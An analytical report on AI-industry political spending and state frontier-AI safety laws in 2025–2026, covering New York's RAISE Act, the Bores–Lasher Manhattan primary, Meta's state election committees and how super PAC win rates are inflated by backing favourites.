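New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models. It required them to write a safety plan, publish a version without sensitive details and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30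 million for later ones.

In December 2025, days after Trump's executive order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the state's AI bill if legislators promised to amend it afterwards. She got them to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's, according to CNBC.

Amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, so the final law mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and what goes wrong. Companies must still report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

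Leading the Future supported this version, yet it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the bill in the state assembly. CNBC attributes that largely to Bores's push for the more aggressive version. The two positions are consistent if the network mainly wants uniform and modest rules. A developer that already complies with California's law has little more to do under New York's, while the original bill would have restricted which models it could release in the state. Bores might also have sought similar restrictions in Congress, where they would apply nationwide.

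An early ad against Bores from the Leading the Future network warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", Michigan Public reported. Vlasto's support for the final act is some evidence that the network can accept regulation, but it also weakens the network's claim that state lawmaking is itself the problem. If a state law is acceptable when it resembles another state's, the network objects to particular rules more than to states making them.

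### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and it protects employees who report dangers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

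Despite these differences, the main requirements do not conflict. A company can publish one detailed framework, report every serious incident within New York's 72-hour deadline and hire an auditor, as Illinois requires. Following the strictest rule on each point costs more than following California's law alone, but it does not require a different model for each state.

### What the patchwork costs

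The best-known estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. S&P Global (2025) reported that the figure assumes a ten-year pause on state and local AI rules and combines lower government purchasing costs with higher tax revenue.

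About $561 billion of the total is added tax revenue that Wagener expects from companies adopting AI faster and becoming more productive. Broadband Breakfast notes that the result depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws barely slow adoption, more than nine-tenths of the savings disappear. The estimate also came out before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot include what companies have spent since then to comply. It covers a broad pause, so it is a poor guide to the effects of the narrow override in the FRONTIER Act.

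CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number of laws is a better measure of the burden on companies, since they do not have to comply with bills that fail, but many of those laws are irrelevant to any given company. For example, a ban on deepfakes in election advertising does not affect a startup that sells scheduling software.

Small firms have more reason to worry about laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's 2024 law requiring notice when AI helps make certain decisions about people. But the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would leave such laws in place, so they would do little for the startups that supporters of preemption often cite.

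### What states do that Congress has not

The US has no general federal law on AI, so some rules exist only because states passed them. Senator Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, said during the defense bill debate that states had to take the lead "because we're not able to", according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. The attorneys general who opposed that bill's preemption plan cited AI scams, chatbots that encourage delusions and inappropriate exchanges with children. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that they were concerned preemption would keep states from responding quickly to new risks.

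Leamer responds that fraud and product liability laws already cover much of this. He has a point about scams, since fraud is illegal whether or not the scammer uses AI. But lawsuits usually come after someone has been harmed, and nobody could fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Liability law also doesn't require developers to tell the government when their models are stolen or when they lose control of them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are useful mainly because they require such reports.

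State laws have also served as models for federal legislation. The June bill used the same $500 million revenue threshold as California and New York, and its drafters said they wanted to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had fewer state laws to draw on.

But state laws may fill a legal gap without making people safer. In December 2026, SB 53 had been in effect for less than a year, and the RAISE Act and SB 315 had not taken effect. A company may also publish a framework without changing how it works. The gap would shrink if Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, whose audits and emergency powers go further than New York's final law. The best remaining argument for state authority would then be speed, because a legislature that meets every year can correct a law long before Congress agrees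 to revise one.

### Evidence that could settle it

In January 2027, developers already subject to California's law will also come under New York's and Illinois's. If they published what they spent on complying with each, outsiders could see how much the second and third laws added. A large extra cost, or a model delayed because the rules differed, would support a federal ceiling. If the companies mostly send the same documents to all three states, the patchwork argument will look weak for frontier safety laws, though it could still hold for laws on hiring or insurance. For laws on the use of AI, it would be better to compare small firms that sell in many states with similar firms that sell in one.

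To test whether states make a difference, researchers would need to know what the incident reports contain and what officials do with them. If a state learned of a dangerous failure before any federal agency did and made the developer fix it, that would be strong evidence for letting states go further than Congress. Illinois's audits could provide similar evidence if auditors found problems that companies had left out of their published frameworks. If the reports only repeated what federal officials already knew, or led to no action, less would be lost by replacing the state laws with an equally strong federal standard.

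## The New York primary over Alex Bores

The dispute over the RAISE Act became an election fight when its sponsor, Alex Bores, ran for Congress in Manhattan. The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on his race. On June 23, 2026, he lost the Democratic primary by four percentage points to Micah Lasher, who had also supported the RAISE Act.

### The candidates

New York's 12th district covers Midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. It has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). Representative Jerry Nadler, first elected in 1992, did not run again, and eight Democrats competed to succeed him.

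Bores represented the East Side in the State Assembly, and Lasher the West Side. Bores, a former computer engineer, had worked for the data company Palantir and says he quit over its immigration enforcement work for the first Trump administration. Lasher had worked for Nadler, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul. Nadler endorsed Lasher on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026).

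Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, was the best-known candidate. George Conway, a former Republican lawyer, ran on holding Trump to account. Nina Schwalbe, a health researcher, wanted to lower Medicare's eligibility age gradually until it covered everyone, according to *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026).

### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

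Leading the Future began spending against Bores in late 2025, according to The Verge's *AI tried to bury this politician*. He had sponsored the strictest state bill on advanced AI and promised to pursue regulation in Congress. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the network had accepted the weakened version of the RAISE Act but still described his views as extreme.

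Beating Bores was unlikely to give the industry a friendlier vote in Congress. Morten Bay, a research fellow at the University of Southern California, told Brown and colleagues that the district was an odd place for Trump-friendly donors to invest because it is so liberal.

The choice to target Bores makes more sense as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that Leading the Future wanted lawmakers to know it would target anyone who pushed AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know they could count on its support. Bores agreed about Leading the Future's motive, saying in his concession speech that some of the most powerful people on the planet had wanted to make him "an example".

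### The money on each side

In early March, City & State (2026) put AI super PACs' spending on the race at hundreds of thousands of dollars. By June 17, six days before the primary, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores, and groups with some Anthropic funding had spent more than $10 million for him, according to Brown and colleagues. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

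Sataua gives later totals of $8.1 million spent by Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million spent by Public First for him. Sledge's total for the two networks is lower, at $21.3 million, which matches Leading the Future's $8.1 million plus the $13.2 million that Molly White's tracker records for Public First's super PACs. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* also puts Public First's spending at roughly $13 million, so Sataua's $15 million probably includes another committee supporting Bores.

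Counts that include every group favoring AI safety are higher still. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cites Politico's tally of around $18 million for Bores, including Larsen's super PAC, and Rogelberg puts the total at $19 million. By either count, Bores's AI backers spent more than twice as much as his AI opponents and about five times the $3.7 million his campaign had raised by June 3.

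Besides the AI money, a super PAC funded by Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher. On the night of the primary, Campbell and Wuthmann found more than $39 million in outside spending in federal records. The total later passed $40 million, the most in any House primary of the cycle and about $370 for each of the 107,890 votes.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have paid for the advertisements, though many reports described the race as a fight between the two companies. OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs, and Anthropic gave to Public First Action on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. Much of the money spent on the race came from the companies' executives, employees and investors.

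### What the advertisements said

Leading the Future's early "patchwork" advertisement was about policy, but by June the network was attacking Bores's integrity. During a televised debate on June 4, three of the five commercials in one break were about him, according to ABC News' *Democrats spar over big tech during debate for coveted congressional district* (2026). Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, claimed in its commercial that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him.

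The other two supported Bores. One used a robotic voice that introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors designed to destroy Alex Bores". The second presented him as a champion of the working class. Attacking Trump's donors made sense in a Democratic primary, where many more voters had strong feelings about Trump than about safety frameworks for AI developers.

The "bought and sold" attack became more plausible as money arrived to support Bores. At the same debate, Lasher said Bores was telling only "half the story", because Anthropic was spending $1 million to elect him and Larsen was spending another $3.5 million. Lasher may have been referring to the $1 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to the super PACs in May. Schlossberg told Bores at a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

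Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said the network had predicted from the start that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds would spend millions on Bores. Leading the Future had started the spending. Larsen said his decision to get involved "resulted directly" from threats to make examples of candidates who want regulation. Brad Carson of Public First denied that his group was Anthropic's tool and said it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything.

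Bores answered that teachers, tech workers and progressive activists had joined his side. "This isn't one company versus another, this is one ideology versus another," he said in a statement.

### How Bores used the attacks

Bores used the spending against him as an argument for his candidacy. His statements opened with the AI donors who had pledged $10 million to stop him, and he told voters at the June debate that he was "terrifying to Trump's megadonors". In March he said the attack ads were helping his name recognition, according to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026).

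Bores was already fairly well known. In a late February survey by Public Policy Polling (2026), 27% of likely primary voters had recently seen, heard or read "a lot" about him and 28% "some". The question did not distinguish between favorable and unfavorable information.

Supporters used the attack to ask for help. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who worry about AI risk, a supporter's post titled *Consider supporting Alex Bores* compared Leading the Future to a great power that attacks a small country to frighten the others. The post also accused the network of pretending to be Bores's supporters while calling for violence, and of paying influencers without disclosing it.

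The effect of Leading the Future's attacks on Bores's own fundraising is less clear. He had raised more than $2.2 million by the end of 2025, the most in the field at the time, compared with roughly $1.4 million for Lasher. In the next five months, as the advertising grew, Bores raised only about $1.4 million more, and by June he was behind both Conway and Schlossberg. Some of his 2025 donors may have been reacting to the first attacks. But the attacks helped him much more by attracting other super PACs than by increasing his campaign's fundraising.

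### The polls

The earliest of these polls are from February 2026, when Leading the Future had already been running ads for some months but most of the spending was still to come.

Many of the polls also had sponsors with an interest in the race. Leading the Future paid Schoen Cooperman Research for one in late February. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) reported a poll for Conway's campaign. A committee supporting Bores paid for Public Policy Polling's poll, according to the political newsletter *Alex Bores New York 12* (Len, 2026). Honan surveyed voters for a group interested mainly in rebuilding Penn Station (*Polling Results*, 2026). The other polls in the table include Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), one by the Democratic firm Tavern Research, and Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling*.

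| Dates (2026) | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| February 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| February 26–27 | Public Policy Polling | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| February 25–March 2 | GQR | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| March 9–13 | Hart Research Associates | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
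| April 16–22 | Honan | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research Associates | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% |
| May 12–14 | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College Polling | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| June 23 | Result | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% |

Three polls taken within about a week of each other in late February put Bores anywhere from 11% to 20%, so it is safer to compare polls from the same firm than polls from different firms. Bores gained 15 points and Lasher 12 between GQR's two polls, while Bores gained 2 and Lasher 6 between Hart's two. Schlossberg's support fell as theirs rose.

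In May, Bores led narrowly in three polls and Lasher in one. A poll for AARP (2026), taken from May 27 to June 1 among Democrats aged 50 and over, had Lasher ahead 32% to 21%. Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes, 41,940 to 37,637. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district, such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

### Did the industry beat its chief opponent?

NOTUS described the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election and a disappointment for Public First. The polls give this reading some support. Bores was roughly level with Lasher in mid-May and lost after the heaviest weeks of advertising, when his rivals repeated the network's charge that he belonged to a company. In a race this close, the attacks could have caused his defeat.

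But his own side and Bloomberg were also spending heavily in those weeks. Leading the Future did not claim credit for the win. Asked about the result, Vlasto told Axios only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, took this as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible. The network could also have been acting out of tact, since Lasher was about to enter Congress and had just criticized both sides.

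### Did the attack backfire?

Calvin argued that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores became much better known. In Hart's March poll he had 19% overall, but among voters familiar with all four main candidates he led Lasher 38% to 24%. Those voters follow politics closely and may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bores still lost after most voters had seen months of advertising about him.

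Lasher had no AI super PAC behind him but gained about as much in the polls as Bores. This is a problem for Calvin's account because it suggests that part of Bores's growth came from voters settling on the two leading candidates.

The views of the winner, Lasher, on AI are a stronger reason to doubt that the industry gained much. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Carson had said "We win either way" before the vote, describing Lasher as also very good on AI.

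However, Lasher's position predated the attack. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched. Public First also lost something, because a lawmaker who votes for AI rules is less useful to it than one who makes them his main cause. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the group had wanted to say it elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

### Endorsements and Bloomberg's money

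Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Most of the Democratic establishment supported him, while Bores had strong union backing, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026). Lasher comfortably won the Upper West Side, which Nadler had represented for more than three decades, and did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side, where Bores had his base.

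Older voters, who favored Lasher, had other priorities. When AARP's pollsters asked them which issue mattered most to their vote, 49% chose threats to democracy. AI was not on the list, so the poll did not measure how many would have chosen it, but only 3% did not pick one of the issues offered.

Bloomberg's $10 million and Leading the Future's $8.1 million brought the money working against Bores to about $18 million, roughly what his AI backers spent for him. Bores therefore lost with outside money about even, although he had a two-to-one advantage if only the AI groups are counted.

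Local support and Bloomberg's money are probably the simplest explanation for Lasher's win, but the AI advertising may also have had an effect. Without Leading the Future's attack, Bores would have avoided $8.1 million in hostile ads, but he would also have gone without much of the support that came in response, leaving him with far less help against Bloomberg's super PAC. The vote count doesn't show whether his chances would have been better without the attack.

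The result rules out the strongest claims about AI money. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores, but he remained a major candidate, and he lost despite more than twice that amount being spent to support him. The result is a poor guide to races where only one network spends, as in most other races. When Kovacevich spoke to Rogelberg three days after the primary, it was the only race in the country that both sides had fought over, and Kovacevich found it hard to see another like it coming.

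## Races for governor and state legislature

Alex Bores drew the industry's attention with a law he had written in the New York State Assembly. State legislators write most American AI laws and governors sign or veto them, so some of the AI money went directly to races for those offices. Jenkins reported for Pluribus News that most of the $20 million or more the Tech Oversight Project had counted in state races by August 2026 went to eight states: Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas. New York was not on the list, and the big fight over AI there took place in a race for Congress.

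### Why federal trackers miss the money

Committees that support candidates for governor or state legislature report to a state agency, such as the Texas Ethics Commission or the Illinois State Board of Elections, rather than to the FEC. Each state decides what they must disclose and when. The $79 million that Tech Influence Watch counted for House and Senate races therefore excludes spending on state races.

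Federal filings sometimes show a transfer to a state committee but not how the committee spent the money. In the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, according to Axios. The transfer appears in Leading the Future's FEC report, but finding out which advertisements American Mission Florida paid for requires checking Florida's records.

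*AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), an online tracker, combined FEC data with Texas and Illinois filings through March 6. The tracker describes its total as a minimum, partly because some state expenditures appear only in periodic bulk filings. Depending on the state's filing schedule, voters may learn about an advertising campaign well after it has started.

State rules on donations differ from federal ones. Companies may not give money directly to federal candidates, but Meta says it gives corporate money directly to candidates where the law allows. In California, an individual can give a legislative candidate up to $5,900 per election, but independent expenditures have no limit, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026).

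### Meta's $65 million

Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections, the largest political effort in its history, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. That is almost two-thirds of the $100 million that The States Project raised for the cycle, according to the group's *2026 Election Results* (2026). The States Project works to end Republican dominance of state legislatures and describes itself as the top funder in nearly every competitive chamber.

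Meta works through four committees organized under Section 527 of the tax code, which covers political organizations. Unlike a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, a 527 group generally has to disclose its donors.

| Committee | Where it works | Whom it supports |
|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | Several states | Candidates of either party |
| Forge the Future Project | Texas at first | Republicans |
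| Making Our Tomorrow | Illinois at first | Democrats |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | California | Candidates friendly to AI and tech companies |

Meta first put the $65 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and the California committee, whose initials spell "META", according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). The American Technology Excellence Project, which received $45 million of it in September 2025, funds the two partisan committees, so adding up what all four received would count some of the money twice.

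Meta said it acted because states were proposing too many burdensome AI bills. Republican strategist Brian Baker and the Democratic consulting firm Hilltop Public Solutions lead the American Technology Excellence Project. When the committee launched, Baker said the country needed state legislators "who will champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries" (Quartz, 2025). Leading the Future makes a similar argument about China, but it wants Congress to take most decisions about AI regulation away from the states. Meta's committees tried to influence the state lawmakers who would keep making those decisions if Congress did not act.

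Spending began in Texas and Illinois in February 2026, shortly before both states' March primaries. Meta was building three AI data centers in Texas, so it had interests there beyond the wording of AI bills. It gave Forge the Future $1.37 million, which *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* lists under February 23, eight days before the Texas primary. In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow entered at least four races for the state legislature. A filing from early March added $66,000 across four of them, which is a small amount even for a legislative primary.

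By March 6, the tracker had counted $1.6 million in independent expenditures by the two committees, about 2.5% of the $65 million. The Tech Oversight Project's August figure includes money from Google and others, so unless it is far too low, Meta's committees had spent at most about a third of the $65 million with less than three months left before the election. The $65 million is therefore best read as a budget, like the sums that Leading the Future and its rivals announced. The records are too limited to judge how many of Meta's candidates in Texas and Illinois won, or how much of the budget Meta eventually used.

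### California

California has the clearest results because CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, followed the state's filings through the election. Spending on races for the Assembly and State Senate had passed $128 million by October 29, compared with $74.2 million in 2022. Johnson and Kimelman found that tech interests had supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups in these races. Tech interests partly or fully funded five of the ten biggest-spending committees.

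In California, candidates from every party run in the same primary and the top two advance to November, so the general election in a heavily Democratic district can be between two Democrats. Outside groups concentrated on such districts and on competitive ones where a Democrat faced a Republican, according to CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026). Advertising can matter more when both candidates are Democrats, because voters can't use party to choose between them.

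In January, Meta and Google launched a joint committee, California Leads, with $10 million. It later spent $17 million supporting moderate Democrats over more left-leaning ones. A second new committee, Grow California, spent $24 million on the same kind of candidate. Together they accounted for 30% of all independent expenditures on the state's legislative races, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). It is unclear whether Meta's share of California Leads came out of the $65 million or was additional.

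Grow California is hard to classify as AI money. Its main funders are the venture capitalist Tim Draper and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Larsen's super PAC spent $3.3 million in Manhattan supporting Bores, one of the country's best-known advocates of AI regulation, but Grow California often favored the same candidates as Meta and Google. *California's legislative races put tech-backed Democrats and Republican gains to the test* (Wolffe, 2026) reported before the vote that both committees have said they hope to be a counterforce to labor unions. Unions and the business groups that oppose them care about wages, taxes and housing as well as AI.

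Wolffe's total of at least $50 million from Silicon Valley companies and investors also measures what the tech industry spent on the legislature for any reason. The $17 million from California Leads is a better guide to what large AI developers spent, although Meta and Google also have an interest in state laws on privacy, social media and data centers.

#### The race in the 67th Assembly District

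The most striking example is the Democratic contest in the 67th Assembly District, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. In April, Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker, had the support of the California Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. Her campaign's polling put her well ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Cerritos city councilmember Mark Pulido.

Between April 9 and the June 2 primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. That is more than the $8.1 million Leading the Future spent against Bores, who was seeking a much more powerful office. Pulido's campaign spent another $600,000. Two local cardrooms, which are gambling businesses, spent $500,000 supporting Briceño.

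Pulido advanced and won the seat in November. Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido got through the primary "because of the $10 million that was spent against me." A losing candidate has a reason to blame the money, and campaigns tend to release polls that flatter them. But if her lead in April was anywhere near as large as her polling suggested, the advertising is the most likely explanation for losing it, since few voters know much about Assembly candidates and her side could not afford to respond.

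Whether AI decided the race is less clear. Airbnb and Larsen had interests of their own, and Airbnb had reason to oppose a former hotel worker who led a union, whatever she thought about AI.

#### What happened in November

At least nine business-backed Democrats won seats in the California Legislature, as did almost all the candidates favored by the new tech-funded committees. One of those candidates, Fresno city councilmember Annalisa Perea, won an Assembly seat with support from a Meta-funded committee, according to *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026).

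Some of that success came from choosing races carefully. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reports that, according to political analysts, the committees mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe districts. Those candidates were very unlikely to lose to a Republican, but they could still lose to another Democrat. The number of wins is weak evidence of the spending's effect unless one also knows which candidates were ahead before the money arrived, and Pulido's race is unusual because this is even roughly known.

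One exception was in the North Bay, where Jackie Elward won the 12th Assembly District. A super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting her Democratic opponent, a Marin County supervisor. Elward, a progressive on the Rohnert Park City Council, had the support of labor unions and made the outside money a theme of her campaign. While canvassing in Petaluma, she told a voter that billionaires should have no part in influencing the race.

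Briceño also had union support, so union support alone cannot explain Elward's win. Elward faced less than half as much outside money as Briceño did, and the money became an issue early in her race, which gave her more time to use it against her opponent. Two races are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

Nine legislators are a small share of the 120-member legislature, and Democrats were already expected to keep their supermajority. But only 13 of the 80 Assembly seats had no incumbent running in 2026, and new members can serve for up to 12 years, so a company that helps elect several of them may deal with them for most of the next decade.

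Critics told Johnson and Kimelman that the tech industry was trying to buy the legislature. The industry replied that it was advocating for itself like any other interest group, and unions did spend millions on the same elections. The comparison is fair in terms of the rules, but the two sides' outside spending in Briceño's primary was far from equal.

### Leading the Future's candidates

Leading the Future spent most of its money on Congress, but it pledged $5 million to help Representative Byron Donalds, a Republican, become governor of Florida. That is about as much as its network spent on Darline Graham, the congressional candidate it supported most heavily. The full $5 million is publicly documented only as a pledge. Leading the Future did send $3 million to American Mission Florida, probably as part of the effort, since WYSU reported that the super PAC had funded a committee supporting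 Donalds.

Donalds was an unusual choice for a network that wants to replace state AI laws. He signaled support for Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI bill of rights, which failed in the 2026 legislative session, and announced a federal bill to regulate data centers. Public First, which had fought the network in Manhattan, also paid for advertisements supporting Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

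Both networks backed Byron Donalds, probably because he was the Republican front-runner. Florida's next governor would decide whether to sign any AI bill the legislature passed, so both had reason to want his attention. *Byron Donalds defeats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor* (Boggs, 2026) reports that Donalds beat Jolly, a former congressman running as a Democrat. Neither network can present the result as a defeat for the other. Donalds's decision on a state AI bill would be better evidence of which network had chosen well.

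In Kansas, Leading the Future spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, the president of the State Senate, who won the Republican primary for governor in August. If it also spent the $5 million it promised in Florida, its spending on the two governor's races came to $5.8 million, on top of the $37.3 million that Molly White's tracker records for the network's congressional races.

The network also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. Zac Moffatt told The Hill in April that "States play a critical role in getting this right". That statement is in tension with the network's objections to state-by-state rules, but the network could want Congress to take over and still prefer friendly state lawmakers until then.

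The network can endorse a candidate without spending money, and the records are too incomplete to show how much it spent on the 18 candidates or how many of them won. Its choice of candidates still suggests how its strategy differs between Congress and the states. In congressional races, the network also supported Democrats, because a federal law will need votes from both parties. One party firmly controls many state legislatures, so a group that wants to stop a bill there may need only that party's support.

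### Groups that favor regulation

Public First did much less in state races. Its known efforts include the Donalds advertisements and the one praising Senator Marsha Blackburn while she was running for governor of Tennessee. The network says it strongly supports state legislatures' work on AI, but it has not published its total spending on state candidates. In July it announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress, which suggests that it gave priority to congressional races.

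The ban on using Anthropic's money for elections also covers state races, which probably discouraged the group from doing more in them. Some of its other donors had given in response to Leading the Future, which was concentrating on Congress.

Guardrails Alliance began only in June 2026, after many states had held their primaries. All the candidates it is known to have supported or opposed were running for Congress. As with Public First, the records are too limited to rule out smaller sums spent on state candidates.

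Daniel Eth's argument that rival donors can cancel out each other's threats has little bearing on state legislatures. In California, the main opposition to tech money came from unions, which had been spending on these races long before AI became an issue. Unions may support AI rules that protect jobs, but they are unlikely to spend heavily on a candidate for backing a bill that requires incident reports or safety audits. A legislator who wants to write such a bill has reason to fear Meta's committees and has no comparable group to rely on.

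### Did the authors of AI laws keep their seats?

Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor in the New York Assembly, and Micah Lasher, a co-sponsor, ran for the same seat in Congress instead of seeking another term in the state legislature. Only one of them could win, and Lasher did. His win shows that sponsoring an AI law did not stop a state legislator from rising to higher office.

The records are too thin to draw conclusions about the act's other sponsors or the sponsors of other states' AI laws. States passed well over 100 AI laws in 2025, many with several sponsors, and most had nothing to do with the developers of advanced models. A list of sponsors who lost would also be misleading by itself, because Republicans lost legislative seats in California and elsewhere for reasons unrelated to AI. A fair test would compare sponsors who faced AI-funded advertising with sponsors in similar districts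 who did not. It would require matching each state's bill records with its campaign filings, including those of committees whose names don't indicate who funds them.

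## Did the money change who won?

By early July 2026, candidates backed by the two AI super PAC networks had won nearly all of their congressional primaries. According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won, one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Alex Bores had lost. In November, most of the candidates the networks had supported in close races lost.

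### How favorites inflate a win rate

A super PAC can back candidates who would win without its help. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. Even in races without an incumbent, the qualities that attract donors, such as good connections or a lead in the polls, also make a candidate likely to win.

Most of the wins by the crypto network Fairshake in 2026 came in races where its candidate was favored. A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it entered, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%, where money could matter. Together, these figures give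 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%, close to Fairshake's own number.

The near-certain wins made up 80% of Fairshake's races, so it could have lost every competitive race and still reported an 80% win rate. Its 56% win rate in the 18 competitive races is also hard to distinguish from luck, since tossing a coin in 18 two-candidate races would pick at least ten winners about 41% of the time. Some of the competitive races were crowded primaries, where a random guess would do worse, so Fairshake's record may be a little better than this comparison suggests.

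Fairshake's record looks worse when measured by dollars instead of races, because it spent the most where it was least sure of winning. About half of its $154.5 million backed candidates who lost. Fairshake had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won.

White's figures for primaries, which combine crypto and AI money, show the same pattern. Her tracker's *Election results* page covers primaries for 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 (91%), but only 72% of their $133.8 million went to the winning side.

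Figures that combine AI and crypto groups are a poor guide to how the AI groups did, because the crypto groups spent so much more. The morning after the election, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of nine of the 12 competitive races called by then. Most of that was crypto money spent in Ohio.

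### The two AI networks' records

In his tracker, White counts a general-election race as competitive if the election forecaster Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up or leaning toward one party. According to White's list and Sataua's list of the closest races, Leading the Future had backed candidates in four competitive November races with a clear result the next day, and one of those candidates won. Public First's side won two of its four races. Two more Leading the Future candidates, Jay Feely in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez in Los Angeles, were in races that White still considered too close to call.

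These numbers are too small to compare with Fairshake's 56%, and some of the money went to the candidates' primaries. The amounts spent are more informative. At least $7.7 million, or about a fifth, of the $37.3 million that Citation Needed records for Leading the Future's network supported candidates who eventually lost. Of that $7.7 million, $5.2 million supported Darline Graham in South Carolina, $1.4 million supported Jackson, and the rest supported Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

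The network spent another $8.2 million against Bores. Citation Needed's *Elections* page usually counts spending against a candidate as successful if the candidate loses, so this money counts as a success even though the seat went to another sponsor of the same AI law. The remaining $21.4 million went to 45 other candidates, an average of about $475,000 each.

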